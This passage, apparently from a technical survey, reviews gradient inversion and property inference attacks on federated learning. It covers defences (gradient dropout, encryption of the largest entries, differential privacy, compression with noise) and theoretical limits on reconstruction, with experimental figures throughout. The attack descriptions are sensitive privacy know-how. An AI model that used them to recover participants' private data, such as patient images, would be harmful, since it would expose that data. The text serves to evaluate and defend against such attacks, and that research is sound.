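The main experiments did not include the attack that had defeated pruning, in which the attacker processes the dummy gradient the same way the participant processes the real one. An attacker could do this with truncation because it follows a fixed rule. The participant also sends the weights used in the decomposition, which reveal the exact length of the gradient in each output channel before truncation.

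Truncation doesn't always change the gradient, either. With a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer has only one component. The entropy and T are then both zero, but the participant must keep at least one component, so he sends the layer's gradient unchanged. If this is the first layer, the server gets a scaled copy of the input. The experiments mostly used convolutional networks, whose early layers have gradients with many components.

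### Replacing entries with noise

Sotthiwat and colleagues' Gradient Dropout drops entries of the gradient rather than neurons. With probability p, the participant keeps an entry and divides it by p. Otherwise, the participant replaces it with zero-mean random noise. The average value of an entry g is therefore unchanged: p · (g/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = g.

With three participants training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 88 percent for p between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 89 percent without a defence. Reconstructions had an SSIM below 0.2. Accuracy also stayed close to the undefended level with 16 participants.

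Sotthiwat and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks at p = 0.6. One removes noise from the gradient before inverting it, and the other trains a network on auxiliary data. The denoising attack could not reconstruct the images, and the trained network recovered rough colours but no fine detail. When the participant instead added ordinary Gaussian noise to all the entries, both attacks could roughly recover the objects.

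Gradient Dropout probably protects the data more through its noise than through the entries it removes, since Liu and colleagues found that removing half of the entries at random gave little protection. If so, its advantage over adding noise to every entry needs explaining. Noise of the same size in all the entries reduced accuracy to about 72 percent, but when p was 0.1, so that noise replaced 90 percent of the entries, accuracy fell by only about three points. The last tenth of the entries seems unlikely to make such a difference unless the experiments applied the two kinds of noise differently.

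An attacker could also exploit redundancy. In a layer with 128 neurons, 128 weight entries depend on each input value. At p = 0.6, about 77 of them survive, all multiplied by the same factor. A method that tolerates outliers might find the pattern these entries share and ignore the rest. The same paper's privacy theorem does not rule this out, since it guarantees only that the shared gradient is far from the true one.

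### Combining defences and encrypting the largest entries

A second measure can protect the gradient entries that a defence leaves exposed. Scheliga and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat PRECODE by ignoring the gradients it randomises. When they also perturbed part of the gradient, the combination prevented reconstruction with less perturbation than would have been needed without PRECODE.

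Combining defences does not always give strong protection. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Soteria together with differential privacy noise and still recovered some image content at moderate noise levels. The combination gave complete protection only when the privacy budget ε was 100 or less. They did not measure how much Soteria contributed.

Selective encryption hides the most revealing gradient entries but keeps them in training, because the server can add encrypted values. Fan and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only the largest 20 percent of the entries reconstructed images about as well as one who saw the whole gradient. An attacker who saw only the smallest 20 percent recovered very little. The "largest values" rule of 2015 therefore shares the entries that this attack needs.

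Fan and colleagues suggest encrypting the largest 80 percent of gradient entries and sending the rest unencrypted, which would reduce the encryption overhead by about a fifth. Encrypting only a few percent would reduce it much further, but the results for Dual Gradient Pruning suggest that this would not be enough. That method withholds the largest 5 percent of entries and most of the small ones, and the adapted attack still worked.

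### The conditions the attacks need

Huang and colleagues found that leading image attacks assume the attacker knows the labels and the batch-normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. These statistics describe the private images, and participants do not have to send them. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the result, the attacks became much weaker without both pieces of information and worked only on low-resolution images.

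Clinical systems raise a related problem. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier attacks were impractical when participants update these statistics during training, but they also designed an attack that works in this situation.

The labels are easier to recover, because an attacker can determine the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient. For batches, the attacker can estimate how many images belong to each class from the size of that gradient's entries.

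Du and colleagues make the broadest case that the threat is limited. They attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and increased the number of local steps the participant took before sending his update. The reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.02 with one step, 0.12 with two and 0.25 with eight. When the participant split his data into ten small batches, the score was about 0.14 whether or not the attacker knew the batch size. Real participants often have thousands of examples and would take far more steps.

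Their other experiments point the same way:

- The attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30.
- Nine networks were most vulnerable early in training. For one of them, VGG-11, the reconstructions were useless after about 15 of 100 rounds.
- Reconstructed photographs of clocks showed the outline of the clock but not the time, and text was unreadable.

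Du and colleagues treat an LPIPS above 0.1 as a sign that an image is unrecognisable, but Huang and colleagues could still recognise images with an average score of 0.35. LPIPS depends on the network that computes it, so the scores may not be comparable, but part of the dispute seems to be about how distorted an image must be to count as protected. A blurry image may hide the text on a letter but still show that a patient has a tumour.

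Other attacks also have limits. Melis and colleagues found that their property inference attack weakened on face images when there were more than about a dozen participants, and that it could not detect some properties at all. Some federated systems have thousands of participants, so these results apply most directly to small groups, such as a few hospitals.

### A reply under more realistic conditions

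Fan and colleagues presented their reply at the same 2025 conference as the survey by Du and colleagues. They blame the older attacks' failures on poor searches rather than on a lack of information in the gradient. In one test, an older attack stopped at a noisy image whose gradient was 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true one. The distance stayed below 0.1 when the researchers added clearly visible noise to the original image, so the search had stopped well short of the answer.

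Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. It compares only the half of the entries that are largest in the dummy gradient. Before each step, it also blends the directions of improvement at the current image and a nearby one, which prevents the search from overshooting. The attacker uses no auxiliary data or batch-normalisation statistics and infers the labels. An attack takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

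To choose realistic settings, Fan and colleagues reviewed published applications and industrial software. Batches usually had 16 to 64 examples, and participants most often took either one local step or one pass through their data. The hardest tests used a pretrained ResNet10 and 100 participants, each with 200 lung and colon cancer tissue images at 224 by 224 pixels. Fan and colleagues ran attacks at six points in training, from the start to round 10,000.

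With one local step, the PSNR was 18.4 for batches of 16 and 16.1 for batches of 64. On photographs of skin lesions it was above 22 even for batches of 64. The next table shows how local steps affected the results on the tissue images with batches of 16, compared with the results of Yue and colleagues' attack, which had access to similar data.

| Local steps | Fan and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
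|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

Twelve steps are roughly one pass through a participant's 200 images. A PSNR of 13.6 is only slightly better than a blind guess of the average colour, which scores about 12 on CIFAR-10, so Fan and colleagues also asked three volunteers to compare the reconstructions with the originals. The volunteers found a strong overlap in content for 20 percent of the images, compared with 0.35 percent for the older attack.

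These results refute the claim that the attacks work only on tiny images or at the start of training. They also confirm that local steps protect the data, since four fifths of the images were unrecognisable after 12 steps, and a participant with 5,000 images and batches of 16 would take more than 300 steps to go through them once. But exposing one patient image in five would still be a serious leak for a hospital, even in a small study.

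### How much the partial measure adds

To find out whether a partial measure is responsible for low leakage in a realistic system, researchers have to compare the same system with and without the measure, using an attack that takes it into account.

Fan and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of local training and of added defences. Going from one local step to 12 reduced the PSNR from about 18 to 13.5 and the model's accuracy from about 90 to 85 percent, without the participants withholding anything. When the researchers added one of the tested defences and made it strong enough to bring the PSNR down to 10, accuracy fell to around 50 percent. Most of the protection that was possible without a large loss of accuracy therefore came from the way the participants trained.

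The number of participants had an even larger effect. With secure aggregation, the attack became much weaker when the server saw only the sum of two participants' updates, and it failed with three. Without secure aggregation, having many participants does not protect any of them from the server. However, the cryptography took about 700 seconds per participant in each round, while the training itself took 2.6 seconds.

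Du and colleagues report a separate benefit from simple changes to the gradient. They tested pruning, rounding, clipping and noise in a system with 100 participants, and one of their attacks was designed for compressed gradients. Rounding each entry to 2 bits prevented reconstruction on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and lowered accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks. However, they counted an accuracy loss of up to 30 percent as acceptable, which weakens their conclusion that most of these measures work.

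Fan and colleagues found rounding less effective. With one local step, it gave full protection only at 1 bit per entry, when the model's accuracy was 10 percent. They did not test 2 bits, the setting Du and colleagues recommend.

Dropout added little protection in a test by Du and colleagues, although they list it among the design choices that make a network harder to attack. When they removed the dropout layer from a small convolutional network, the LPIPS of the reconstructions changed from 0.0044 to 0.0043.

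## What theory says about partial updates

Some mathematical results hold for every possible attack, including untried ones, and help explain why withholding part of an update so often leaves the data exposed.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the data in a batch, G the complete gradient and P the part that the participant shares after pruning, random selection or projection. The participant computes P from G without going back to the data, so the data processing inequality gives

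I(X; P) ≤ I(X; G),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The same holds if X is a single property of the batch. An attacker with unlimited computing power therefore never learns more from part of a gradient than from all of it.

But the inequality does not quantify how much information is lost. The shared part reveals something about the data unless the two are statistically independent, and it may determine the input completely, as a single gradient row did in the earlier examples.

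When a property of the batch shifts many gradient entries slightly, an attacker can lose nine tenths of the entries and still detect the property almost as accurately. Suppose that each of 10,000 entries is on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher when the batch has the property, and that the entries are independent and normally distributed. An attacker who adds up all the entries has an AUC of almost exactly 1. With a random tenth of the entries the AUC is still 0.99, with 1 percent it is 0.76, and with 0.1 percent it is 0.59. Real entries are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

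The inequality compares P and G within one round. Selective sharing also changes the model that participants receive in the next round, and the inequality does not determine whether later gradients will reveal more or less. It does not cover dropout even within one round, because a participant who uses dropout runs a different network and gets a gradient that nobody could compute from the ordinary one. Property inference can therefore improve with dropout, as it did in the 2018 test, without contradicting the inequality.

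### The least-privilege trade-off

Ideally, an update would help with the task and reveal nothing else. Melis and colleagues suggested that models might learn only the features relevant to their task. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) formally defined this idea and proved that it conflicts with usefulness.

Let X be an example such as a photograph, Y its label for the task, such as "smiling", and Z what the participant shares about it. They measure the usefulness of Z by how much it improves the best possible guess of the label:

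U = log₂ ( Pr[correct guess of Y from Z] / Pr[correct guess of Y without Z] ).

If Z raises the accuracy of this guess from 50 to 90 percent, U is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85.

The label alone may reveal other attributes, which Stadler and colleagues call the fundamental leakage of the task. In their collection of face photographs, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so anyone who learns the first also learns something about the second. Since participants can't avoid this, the definition counts only what Z adds. Z satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

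Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y] ≤ 2^γ.

By the theorem, no Z can satisfy this principle with parameter γ and also have U greater than γ. In the example above, the attacker must therefore be able to guess some attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often with Z as with the label alone. The result also holds if usefulness is measured by mutual information, and it does not depend on how the model was trained.

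The proof assumes that every label has a nonzero probability for every example. Knowing the label then rules out no example, and the most that Z can reveal about X is the same whether or not the attacker knows the label. Because Y is linked to Z only through X, a version of the data processing inequality implies that Z reveals at least as much about X as about Y.

#### What the theorem rules out

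If the theorem's assumptions hold, no technique can produce useful representations that hide every attribute except the label. But the attribute that leaks may not be sensitive. In the proof, it is close to a serial number for the example, which an attacker has almost no chance of guessing. If that chance is one in a million, multiplying it by 1.8 does little harm. The theorem also allows a participant to hide a particular attribute, such as gender, by giving up some accuracy.

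The assumption about labels is realistic for subjective tasks, such as judging whether someone is smiling. If the example determines the label with certainty, a participant can satisfy the principle perfectly by sending only the label. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of a labelling error would make the theorem apply in full, because the definition gives so much weight to rare cases.

The theorem does not strictly apply to gradients. It assumes that the participant computes Z from the example alone, but a gradient also depends on the label. It also treats Z as useful if it predicts the example's label, whereas a gradient is useful if it improves the model.

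Stadler and colleagues therefore tested gradients separately, repeating the 2018 property inference attack on the face photographs. They gave the attacker the gradients from all layers of a small convolutional network. For every task they tried, the attacker gained more on at least one other attribute than the model gained on its own task. An attacker who directly saw the network's internal features gained even more.

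These were ordinary attributes of people's faces, so the leak extended beyond artificial serial numbers. In related tests on features instead of gradients, a model trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender. When the researchers trained models to suppress the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked more.

### When a gradient determines the data

Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, prove that one gradient can be enough to identify a whole batch, even if the model has never been trained and the attacker knows nothing about the data beforehand. Their main result concerns a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Hidden neuron j has weights wⱼ, and the gradient entry for its output weight is

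gⱼ = r₁σ(wⱼ·x₁) + r₂σ(wⱼ·x₂) + … + r_bσ(wⱼ·x_b),

where x₁ to x_b are the examples, σ is the activation function and each r is the network's error on one example. Every neuron thus provides a different measurement of the same batch, and the attacker knows the weights behind each measurement.

The attack combines these measurements in three steps:

1. Multiply each gⱼ by a table of cubic expressions in the neuron's weights.
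2. Average the tables over all neurons. The result is approximately a sum with one term for each example, and each term contains the products of every three of that example's values.
3. Split this sum into its terms and read off the examples.

The cubic expressions are essential because a sum of products of three values can be split in only one way if the examples are linearly independent. If the products had only two values, many different sets of examples could give the same sum, the same ambiguity that low rank alone leaves in a batch gradient.

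The attack needs only the gradient of the output weights. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, these weights make up one in 3,073 of the network's parameters, or about 0.03 percent. A participant could withhold the entire gradient of the first layer and still reveal the images if the hidden layer is wide enough.

The network's width must grow roughly in proportion to the number of input values, and the batch can contain no more than about the fourth root of that number. For 3,072 input values, the fourth root is about 7, although the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the activation function is linear, the gradient reveals only a weighted sum of the examples, and if it is quadratic, only the space they span. Wang and colleagues recovered the examples with small errors in experiments that used synthetic data, a network with 5,000 hidden neurons and batches of two.

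Researchers conclude that when a gradient matching attack fails, the cause is more likely to be a poor search than a lack of information in the gradient. Searching for data that match a gradient is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a single example. This difficulty may protect some participants in practice, but only until someone finds a better search method for the networks they use.

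#### Exact recovery from larger batches

*SPEAR++* (2025) presents such a method for fully connected layers with ReLU. The earlier version, *SPEAR*, tried random groups of gradient rows until it found one where ReLU had left zeros in the right places, and the expected number of tries grew exponentially with the batch size.

The errors for any one image are a weighted combination of b known columns, where b is the batch size. In the new version, the attacker searches more directly for weights that make as many entries of this combination as possible zero. Counting zeros doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so he minimises the sum of the absolute values instead, which also drives many entries to exactly zero. He repeats this from up to a million random starting points and keeps the best combinations. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 batches that the attack recovered almost perfectly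 from the first layer of a fully connected network.

| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different optimisation method raised the last figure to 77 percent. The largest batch the attack can handle grows with the layer's width, though slightly more slowly.

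These results suggest that a participant who withheld whole rows, sending only those of 1,000 out of 4,000 neurons, would leave the attacker with the equivalent of a 1,000-neuron layer. A layer of that size was still enough to recover 65 images. Withholding scattered entries should hinder the attacker more, because he would have to fill in the missing entries before separating the images.

The attack still recovered 92 percent of batches of 150 images after 75 local training steps (15 passes in mini-batches of 30), although the researchers accepted less precise reconstructions in this test. Just 12 steps greatly weakened the attack on medical images described earlier, but that attack targeted a convolutional network, and exact recovery of images requires a fully connected first layer.

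#### When many batches fit the same update

According to *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, however, an update does not determine the batch if it contains fewer numbers than the batch has unknown values. If the update also changes smoothly with the data, other batches arbitrarily close to the true one produce exactly the same update.

This condition is hard to meet with complete gradients. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs would need about 3,600 images to meet it. If the participant shares only 0.1 percent of the gradient entries, four images are enough. Heavy pruning can therefore make exact reconstruction impossible for an attacker with no other information.

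However, the other batches may differ imperceptibly from the true one, and the paper notes that its theorem does not rule out accurate approximate reconstruction. An attacker who knows what photographs look like can also discard most of the alternatives. The theorem does not apply directly to text, because changing a word slightly usually produces a string that isn't a word.

### Lower bounds on the attacker's error

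A stronger guarantee would put a minimum on the error of every attacker. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, derive one from the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result about how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from noisy measurements. If the data have n values, the expected squared error of any reconstruction is at least

n² / (F + nP).

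P measures how much the attacker knows in advance and is close to zero if he knows almost nothing. F measures how much the shared numbers reveal. Each shared entry adds to F the square of its sensitivity to the data, divided by the variance of its noise.

Suppose P is zero and all gradient entries have the same sensitivity and noise. Sharing only a tenth of them divides F by ten and so raises the minimum error tenfold, as does multiplying the noise variance by ten. But as the noise approaches zero, F grows without limit and the minimum error falls to zero, whatever share of the entries the participant withholds. Pruning therefore raises the minimum error only if there is noise. Chen and colleagues note that, without noise, accurate reconstruction is possible in theory when more entries remain than there are values in the data.

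The bound also implies which entries to withhold. An entry helps training in proportion to its square, so participants should prune the entries that are most sensitive to the data relative to their size. (The printed theorem selects the entries with the smallest ratio of sensitivity to size, apparently by mistake, since pruning those would protect the data least.) Ordinary pruning considers only size, which doesn't determine how strongly an entry responds to changes in the data.

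On CIFAR-10, pruning 70 percent of the entries in this way balanced protection and training better than ordinary pruning of 90 percent. The experiments used the attack of Geiping and colleagues without adapting it to pruning, so they may overstate the protection. The method also requires a lot of extra computation, because the participant has to estimate the sensitivity of every entry.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks with two layers. Pruning raises their lower bound by a factor of 1/√(1 − q), where q is the pruned entries' share of the gradient's total squared sensitivity. If pruning removes 90 percent of the entries but only half of the squared sensitivity, the bound rises by about 40 percent. This bound is also proportional to the noise, so it is zero without noise.

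They proved that their attack succeeds against dropout but could not prove the same for pruned gradients. Their proof needs the weights of the remaining neurons to look random, and pruning selects entries according to the data. They take this as a sign that pruning may protect better than dropout, but the failure of one proof does not rule out another attack.

### What differential privacy guarantees

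Differential privacy limits how much replacing one record can change the probability of any output, whatever an attacker already knows. Pruning alone cannot provide this guarantee. Suppose a participant shares a gradient entry of 0.45, and replacing one record would change it to 0.46. Without noise, the probability of seeing 0.45 is 1 for the first dataset and 0 for the second, a difference that no finite ε allows. Choosing entries at random or using dropout does not generally solve the problem, because the participant still shares exact values.

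A method can violate differential privacy and still prevent reconstruction. Liu and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose update reveals only the sum of the inputs. Revealing the exact sum violates differential privacy, but an attacker can't work out the individual inputs from it without further information. They therefore consider differential privacy stricter than necessary for preventing reconstruction. The strictness is appropriate for membership inference, where the attacker may know every record but one.

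#### One record or a whole participant

Record-level differential privacy does not stop property inference, because its guarantee weakens when a property depends on many records. The probability of any output can change by a factor of at most exp(ε) when one record changes, and at most exp(kε) when k records change. At ε = 0.1, the limit for 100 records is a factor of about 22,000. An attacker may therefore learn that a participant's photographs often show a certain person without being able to tell whether any particular photograph was in the data.

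*Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model of creditworthiness. Record-level privacy hides each customer's finances, while participant-level privacy can also hide the average income of a bank's customers, because it limits the effect of the bank's entire dataset on the model. This limit bounds every attack that Melis and colleagues tested, including property inference.

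Participant-level privacy is difficult to achieve in small groups. The usual method shortens any participant's update longer than C, then adds noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum of the updates. The noise must be large enough to hide any one participant, however many take part. The sum of a thousand updates that point in similar directions is much larger than this noise, but the sum of a handful may be too small to distinguish from it.

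Large systems can also use less noise if the server picks a small random fraction of the participants in each round, because an observer cannot tell whether a given participant took part. Kerkouche and colleagues picked 100 of 6,000 participants per round and needed a σ of 1.54 to keep ε at 1 over 200 rounds. If 30 participants all took part in every round, a standard formula gives a σ of about 70 for the same guarantee. The sum would also contain 30 updates instead of 100, so the noise would be about 150 times as large relative to the combined update.

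Melis and colleagues tried participant-level privacy with up to 30 participants, and the joint model failed to converge. They explain that the method is meant for thousands of users, and they knew of no alternative that trains an accurate model with only a few. Small groups therefore lack this protection, even though property inference works best against them.

Stadler and colleagues show that least-privilege learning cannot provide the missing protection without a significant loss of accuracy, although Melis and colleagues had hoped it would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does. Under local differential privacy, participants add noise to their own data before sharing it. Any method that satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε also satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε, so both are subject to the same limit on usefulness.

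### Compression combined with noise

Partial updates can be useful when participants add noise. They add it to every entry they send, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries sent. Sending a twentieth of the entries makes the noise about 4.5 times smaller relative to the maximum length of an update, for the same privacy guarantee.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested this with compressive sensing, which recovers a long list of mostly small numbers from a few combinations of them. Each participant sends a few weighted sums of its update's entries, with a share of the noise added. Secure aggregation hides the individual messages, and the server recovers an approximate update from the noisy total.

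They compared this with a simpler method in which all participants send the same random selection of entries, redrawn every round. The table shows the best accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In the runs with noise, ε was at most 1.

| Share sent | Random entries, no noise | Random entries, noise | Compressive sensing, no noise | Compressive sensing, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
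| 5% | 73% | 73% | 82% | 78% |
| 10% | 78% | 77% | 85% | 73% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% | 87% | 66% |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 87% | 61% |

Adding noise to the complete update reduced accuracy from 87 to 61 percent. When participants sent only 5 percent with compressive sensing, accuracy with noise was 78 percent. Random selection of 20 percent gave 80 percent accuracy but required about four times as much data traffic. Selective sharing can therefore make a private model considerably more accurate, but the privacy comes entirely from the noise.

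The benefit depends on the data. In a second experiment, 5,011 participants trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients would die during their stay. With noise, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on those who survived) was 70 percent when participants sent complete updates and 69 percent when they sent 5 percent of each update. Compression saved most of the bandwidth but did not improve accuracy.

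Both experiments had thousands of participants. In a group of 30, sending a twentieth of the entries would make the noise only about 4.5 times smaller relative to the update, too little to offset the roughly 150-fold disadvantage calculated above.
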